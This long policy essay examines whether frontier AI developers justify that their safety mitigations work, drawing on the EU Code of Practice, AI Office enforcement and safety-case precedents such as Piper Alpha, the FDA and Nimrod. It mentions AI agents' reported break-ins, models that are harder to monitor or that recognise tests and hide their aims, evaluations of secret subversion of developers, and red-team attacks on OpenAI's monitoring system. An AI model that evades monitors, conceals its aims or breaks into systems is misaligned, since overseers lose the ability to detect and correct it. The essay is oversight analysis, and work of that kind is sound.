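A signatory has to begin its reasoning in its framework. It defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what models can do, and has to justify how its use of those tiers ensures that the risk is acceptable. The risks always include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. The signatory must leave a safety margin, partly to allow for mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

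The rest of the argument goes into a model report, which the company writes before it places a model on the European market. The report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company in the illustration would have to write that its argument fails if attackers can open many more than three accounts each. If the company later learned that forged identity documents had become cheap, it would have to update the report.

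Other provisions require most of the evidence that such a justification needs. The report must compare the risk after mitigations to the risk from the model when testers draw out its full abilities. It must explain how each safety mitigation is robust enough under attack and what its limits are. The more a company's conclusion depends on a mitigation, the more thoroughly the company must test it. The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so readers can interpret the results themselves.

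CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". A company that fully complied with it would produce something close to a safety case.

The Code still lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can express the estimate as a word such as "moderate". The Code also contains no performance targets. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, said not to expect any in the final version, and made the reporting duties more precise instead. A signatory could therefore justify a filter that stops 90% of attacks or one that stops 99.9%, but would have to use its own criteria either way. Whether a weak justification passes depends on the regulator who reads it.

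The Code also lets a company treat a new model as "similarly safe" if it poses no materially greater risk than a reference model. Any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference unless there is reason to think its risks unacceptable, even if nobody ever argued that it was safe. This matters little for a company's most capable new model, which will usually outperform those older models, but it lets a company that is catching up avoid outside evaluation and publication.

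### Who reads the model reports

The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Signatories must submit it in full by the time they release the model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The AI Office must keep the report confidential, so a company can name the topic its filter handles worst without telling attackers. This removes most of the reasons developers publicly give for secrecy.

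A developer may submit the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. Even then, it must immediately provide an interim report that justifies why the risk is acceptable. It can delay the full description of its tests, but it must work out that justification before releasing the model.

The Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve the report before a model is released, though, so a company can release the model the day it submits the report. An aircraft regulator can keep a plane on the ground until it is satisfied with the analysis, whereas the AI Office has to find a weakness in the report and then act against a model people are already using.

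The public sees much less. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations. Samwald and colleagues don't list the justification as a requirement. A company could therefore send the AI Office forty pages on why its filter is good enough, publish two paragraphs saying that it has a filter, and comply with the Code.

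Outside evaluators have a stronger position in the Code than METR had in its reviews of Anthropic. Companies must bring in qualified independent evaluators before releasing most new models, unless an early search finds none, and must give other evaluators free access after the release. A company can't normally delay publication by these later evaluators for more than 30 business days, while Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its section on automated research. But the evaluators test the model, and the Code doesn't require anyone outside the company other than the AI Office to judge whether the company's reasoning is sound.

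### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them. On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, a far stronger reason to comply than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

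The AI Office used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One set of questions concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found supervision "very cooperative" until then, and reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

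Security and external evaluation are closely related to whether mitigations work, but a company can answer questions about them by describing what it does. It would be harder to answer with a description alone if asked why it believes the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office may well have asked this, since companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55, but it has not published the questions or the answers.

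The summer's incidents then took over much of the correspondence. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a secondhand account of a Euronews report, says the two companies volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

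On November 6, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This question concerns whether a mitigation still works, because a developer can monitor a model by reading its reasoning only if that reasoning stays readable.

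Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Lisbon three days later that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the answers. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations are also possible. She complained that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

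Virkkunen also called testing by outside experts an obligation under the Act. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The explicit requirement for outside testing is in the Code, so a company such as Meta could contest it.

Her complaint about incidents points to a limit of any reporting system. A regulator that relies on a company's account learns only what the company has noticed, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its filter was off for contractors. The Commission seems aware of this limit. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that it has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

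In late November, critics still thought the AI Office depended too heavily on what companies told it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, and wanted the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market.

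American enforcement has also begun with requests for documents, but under consumer law. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on October 14 the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, protective measures and marketing materials. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with what they knew. But it is investigating after the fact, and it would have little to compare if a developer had made no definite claims.

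### Before and after each duty began

If developers omit these arguments because the law doesn't require them, the arguments should start to appear when legal requirements begin. The table lists some of the main publications alongside the dates when those requirements began. The versions and dates of the 2025 frameworks come from the Future of Life Institute (2025), which compared five of them with the Code.

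| Demand | Published afterwards | Public argument that mitigations suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024, voluntary | Most of the twelve frameworks, and Anthropic's report on its filter (May 2025) | From Anthropic, under its own policy |
| EU duties, August 2, 2025 | xAI's framework (August 20), Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (September 22) | In part from Google DeepMind, on security levels |
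| SB 53, January 1, 2026 | Anthropic's first Risk Report (February), Google's version 3.1 (April), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May) | From Anthropic, under its own policy |
| EU enforcement, August 2, 2026 | Anthropic's August Risk Report, OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases for training (September) | From Anthropic, under its own policy |

Developers did respond to demands for frameworks. The Seoul commitments set a deadline of February 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework with the Californian and European laws in mind. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has also made frameworks easier to write by giving developers a sample text that draws on both the Code and SB 53.

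The European duties did not lead to public arguments in the same way. xAI published its framework 18 days after the duties began and later scored 10% or less for measurable safeguard thresholds, as did the companies that had published earlier. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, published seven weeks after the duties began, was vaguer than the second about which internal bodies review its decisions. The Code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that OpenAI, a signatory, make its thresholds measurable.

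Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most important change, but their timing leaves it unclear whether regulation prompted them. The first came out less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's policy requires one every three to six months. The Code requires an updated model report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, and SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months by default. The similar intervals suggest that Anthropic had the laws in mind when it set the schedule, but neither law required it to publish the analysis.

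The result in California fits the explanation well. SB 53 requires developers to describe their mitigations but not to justify them, and they published descriptions. Their continued silence on whether the mitigations work therefore doesn't show whether they would justify them if required to. Stelling and colleagues add that discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify, so even a regulator determined to enforce a framework might be able to enforce little of it.

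The European evidence is harder to interpret because, under the law, developers submit the argument privately. If OpenAI, Google and xAI have followed the Code, each has given the AI Office a detailed justification for every new model that requires one. The change that the explanation predicts may therefore have already happened in documents that outsiders cannot read. Those documents may instead contain long descriptions of mitigations followed by a sentence stating that the risk is acceptable.

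The little that outsiders can see doesn't settle this. The AI Office needed more information after reading what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, but those documents concerned particular break-ins. METR's pilot assessment of early 2026 covered three signatories, but it didn't check arguments that the companies had written.

Too little time has also passed for a firm result. Before August 2026, a signatory that submitted a weak justification risked no fine. The AI Office has had four months since then and has spent much of that time asking about incidents. Companies may improve their reports once the Office rejects one.

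Before August 2025, a company might have published no argument that its mitigations work because nobody had required it to write one. The Code removed that reason for any signatory that has since released a new frontier model. Such a company has either written the justification and kept it private, or failed to do what it signed up to do. If it has written one, it may be withholding it because of secrecy, legal caution or competition, or simply because no law requires publication.

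The European duty also can't explain why the companies that accepted it publish very different amounts. Anthropic publishes a claim-by-claim analysis of its mitigations, while xAI's framework contains no argument that its mitigations are sufficient.

### Anthropic's argument came before the law

Anthropic published its argument for the filter on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, more than two months before the European duties applied and seven months before SB 53 took effect. No regulator could have punished it for publishing a list of classifiers instead. A developer can therefore make the argument without being legally required to.

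Anticipation of regulation probably does not explain why Anthropic published its argument. The AI Act had been law since 2024 and the third draft of the Code had been public for two months, so OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expected the same regulation, but they published nothing comparable that spring. The standard that Anthropic argued it had met also came from its own policy.

Anthropic's case therefore counts against the claim that only a regulator can get a developer to argue that its mitigations work. It supports the broader claim that developers make this argument only when a rule requires it, since Anthropic did so because its own rule required it. Companies that had promised only stress tests or evaluation results made no such argument.

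Unlike a law, a rule that a company makes for itself is one the company can change, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it turned many of its promises into recommendations. Such a rule also binds only companies that choose to adopt it, and most of the twelve never adopted one that required them to publish an argument. The Code does apply to some of those companies. In its public framework, xAI promises only evaluation results, but by signing the Code's safety chapter it also agreed to give the AI Office a detailed justification. If xAI has done so, the Code has produced an argument that xAI's own policy never required, though only xAI and the AI Office can judge whether it is any good.

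## What would lead developers to publish the argument

Each of the five explanations suggests a remedy, and trying the remedy also tests the explanation. If the remedy removes the supposed obstacle and companies still publish only lists of mitigations, something else was stopping them.

| If the obstacle is | The matching remedy | What should then appear |
|---|---|---|
| Immature science | Shared test standards | Comparable failure rates from rival companies, without any new law |
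| Secrecy | A full argument for a reviewer, with a public summary and verdict | Public summaries with named reviewers and some unfavourable verdicts |
| Legal exposure | Protection for candid statements | Numerical safeguard thresholds in frameworks, and admitted weaknesses |
| Competition | The same duty on every developer | Arguments from all the companies at about the same time |
| No demand for proof | No release without a justified claim that mitigations suffice | A full argument dated before each release, and some delayed releases |

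### Removing one obstacle at a time

Shared test standards are the easiest remedy to try. Developers could agree on how much time and skill the attackers in a test should have, what counts as a successful attack, and how to report uncertainty. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a start by recommending ways to design valid tests of frontier models. But a standard can't make tests more predictive than the science allows. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings tested. Developers might therefore be able to compare how often their filters fail long before they can compare estimates of residual risk.

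If secrecy is the obstacle, a company can give the full argument to a reviewer and publish a summary with the reviewer's verdict. Biological weapons are the hardest case. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If no review appears, readers won't know whether SecureBio found a serious flaw or hasn't finished.

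Legal protection would have to be narrow. A law could stop people who sue a developer from using its honest risk estimate as an admission of fault, while leaving the developer liable for carelessness and for statements it knew were false. Since 1995, American securities law has similarly protected companies' forecasts from investors' lawsuits if the forecasts carry meaningful warnings. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) studied 523 high-technology companies and found that more of them issued forecasts after the change. If developers leave safeguard thresholds out of their frameworks because they fear lawsuits, they should start including numerical thresholds soon after a comparable AI law takes effect.

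That fear may be growing. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If developers describe incidents less specifically in their next reports than they did in this year's, legal caution would be a plausible reason.

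Requiring every developer to publish the argument would address competition, because no company could save money by leaving it out. GovAI argued early in 2026 that it would expect Anthropic to push harder for regulation if the company blames a collective action problem. By June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for binding rules like those for cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under Anthropic's proposal, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that the company also wants a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers can't pick the most lenient one.

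A legal duty to publish a report doesn't guarantee a good one. If competition is the main obstacle, the duty should lead companies that never promised an argument to publish reports about as detailed as Anthropic's. If they publish the shortest report the law allows, competition was only part of the problem. The strongest remedy is to forbid a release until the developer has justified its claim that the mitigations are enough. Two older industries have tried such a rule.

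### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by the American company Occidental, and 167 men died. British law at the time mostly prescribed equipment and procedures. Approved bodies certified that platforms met the requirements. An operator could comply without arguing that its crew would survive a large fire. About a year earlier, a report had warned Occidental that nobody could fight a fire fed by the platform's main gas pipelines, which would take days to empty. Managers thought such a fire too unlikely to plan for.

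A government inspector had visited the platform a month before the explosion. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found the inspections superficial. He made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted all of them. The main one was to require each operator to submit a safety case.

The regulations came into force in May 1993. An operator had to show that its management system was adequate and that it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, and reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, had to accept the safety case before the platform could operate. HSE guidance also set a numerical threshold for the refuge where the crew would shelter, which should fail no more often than about once in a thousand years.

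Operators of existing platforms had until November 1993 to submit their cases and could not keep operating after November 1995 without an accepted one. According to HSE, every installation met both deadlines. The second deadline came more than seven years after the disaster but only two and a half years after the rule took effect. The industry says it spent about £1 billion on safety in the first years after the disaster, partly to move emergency shutdown valves and to isolate pipelines on the seabed. Much of this work began before the regulations, so it was partly a response to the deaths and the inquiry.

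The rule made every operator write the argument, but an accepted safety case didn't guarantee that the safeguards stayed in good condition. HSE inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that companies varied widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment, and that some varied just as much between their own platforms. The regulations didn't require operators to publish their safety cases, although workers' safety representatives could see them. Unless it also required publication, a similar rule for AI would leave outsiders without the argument, as the European Code does.

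### Drugs already on sale

A 1938 US law required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but not that it worked. A company could support its claims with testimonials from doctors. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

Congress changed this in October 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. Makers now needed "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that a drug had the effects they claimed, and the FDA had to approve the drug before sale. The law also applied to drugs approved since 1938, after a two-year grace period.

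In 1966, the FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review these older drugs. Thirty expert panels examined more than 3,000 products and about 16,000 claims. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still undecided. Doctors had for years prescribed many of the products found not effective, which made up nearly a third of those the FDA had decided on.

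That share can't tell us how many AI filters would fail. But the makers of the failed drugs had mostly believed in them, and so had many of their customers, so a developer's own confidence in an untested safeguard is weak evidence that it works. Upjohn, one of the makers, went to court to keep its antibiotic combination Panalba on the market. In 1970, a federal appeals court held that commercial success and wide use by doctors were not substantial evidence.

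The history of drug regulation also suggests that a rule doesn't have to wait for the science. Researchers had run modern randomised trials since the 1940s, but the FDA didn't define an adequate and well-controlled study in its regulations until 1970, eight years after Congress had demanded one. The legal demand gave companies a reason to pay for better trials. A rule for AI might give developers a similar reason to pay for better tests of safeguards, if the regulator accepted honest statements of uncertainty at first.

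The review took more than two decades partly because older drugs stayed on sale while their makers contested the findings. An AI regulator would have a smaller backlog because developers replace their models quickly. METR reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and had evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 by September. A rule that covered only new models would therefore soon cover most use. The FDA now publishes its reviewers' reports on new drugs after removing trade secrets, so a regulator can explain its decision without publishing everything a company submitted.

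### Where the comparison with AI fails

Attackers look for gaps in an AI system's safeguards and read the published evidence about them, unlike a gas fire on a platform or a patient's illness. A drug that worked in a good trial will usually work in similar patients next year, while a filter that passed its tests in May may fail in June because someone has published a new jailbreak. An AI rule would need to require continued testing and repair after release, and specify when a developer must restrict access.

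Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. If a model might hide its aims, a regulator that demanded proof from behaviour alone could be asking for something nobody can yet provide. The regulator would then have to stop all such releases or accept a weaker argument, for example that monitors would catch the model in time.

AI regulators also have less time. HSE had two years to assess the existing platforms, whereas a two-year review of an AI model would outlast the model's commercial life. Faster reviews need more staff with technical knowledge, and AI developers compete for the same people. HSE could also draw on records of leaks and fires, and FDA reviewers could count recoveries, but nobody has a similar record for catastrophes caused by AI.

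Occidental had strong reasons of its own to prevent the fire that destroyed its platform and killed many of the people working on it. Most victims of a biological attack, however, would have no connection to the developer whose model helped the attacker. This strengthens the case for a rule, because the developer would suffer less of the harm if its argument were wrong.

### The Nimrod safety case

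Requiring a safety case can also produce a worthless one. In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, working with the Ministry of Defence, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before. The safety case covered the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, but rated the risk there as tolerable.

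Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and it had not told the Ministry of Defence how many. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave stressed above all that a safety case should be a search for danger, and he suggested calling it a "risk case" instead.

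A reader can detect this kind of document by asking what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying, which seemed to prove it safe, were also consistent with a rare and growing danger. METR (2026) found a related flaw in Anthropic's staff survey, where no possible answer could have shown that the chance was very low.

An accident-free record is especially weak evidence about rare catastrophes. In the invented example at the start, the year would have a 99% chance of passing without a catastrophe even if there were no filter and all ten attackers got their answer. With the filter and a limit of three accounts each, the chance is 99.9%. Because these chances are so close, a year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that a company's filter works.

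The reader can also pick a few hazards in the document and trace each to a test result or a named person's decision to accept the risk. For most hazards in the Nimrod safety case, the reader would have found neither. A reviewer's signature adds little unless the reviewer says what evidence it examined and where it disagreed. A safety case that reports no failed tests, doubtful assumptions or changes made after testing deserves suspicion, because a serious search for danger usually finds some.

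### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would give evaluators the same access.

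The evaluators would mainly check whether a company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as Amodei puts it in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An evaluator inside Anthropic might have noticed that the filter was off for contractors. But a company can follow all its practices and still have inadequate safeguards, so the evaluators would also need to judge the argument that the practices are enough.

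By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. Reuters reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR had asked Anthropic to drop the veto it held over the earlier review, so these terms are an improvement. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms of those agreements in detail.

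| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
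| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's work is the closest to testing an efficacy argument. It will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish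 it independently.

Critics say this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. thezvi notes that none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the original proposal.

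Independence is also a problem at Anthropic, which named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

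Outside reviewers had already produced some results by December. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the one on misalignment in October and the one on automated research in November. METR also reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, a direct test of a mitigation, and had found several new vulnerabilities. If OpenAI's November agreements work as intended, its next safety case should list which of these vulnerabilities the company has fixed and how much the fixes lowered the risk.

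### The proposed standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to test frontier models before release. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by American brokers that supervises them under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

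OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported its planned name by the end of that month. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they now intend to go ahead without it and hope to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

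Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and obey its rules. Without the government's involvement, the new body would lack that power, and an AI company could leave if it disliked a result. Rubio-Licht reports that Musk has suggested developers test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and motive to find a weak filter, but they might also exaggerate what they found.

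Hassabis's plan also concentrates on testing for dangerous capabilities in hacking, biology and deception. These tests show whether a model needs strong mitigations, but not whether its mitigations work. Developers would be more likely to publish their arguments if the body also tested models with their safeguards switched on and set a common format for the results. The sign of success would be two rival developers publishing how often their safeguards fail against the same attacks, and why they think those rates are low enough.

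### Whether companies act on outside findings

An outside finding changes little if the company can ignore it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. In it, Casper, Singh and colleagues identified 211 adverse findings about particular models or developers that might amount to a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. The paper's abstract mentions only one case in which a finding led to binding policy action.

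These figures count a response only if the company documented a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding. A developer that quietly repaired its filter would have counted as not responding. The true share of ignored findings is therefore probably lower than 86%, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

A rule could close this gap by requiring the company to respond to an evaluator's findings within, say, 30 days. The company would not have to agree with every evaluator, but it would have to publish what it had changed or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable without a change. If an evaluator reported that 5% of attacks succeed, the company could repair the filter and publish the new success rate, or argue that 5% is low enough because attackers need hundreds of successful answers. Either reply would contain part of the argument that developers now leave out,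 and the evaluator could say whether it was convinced.
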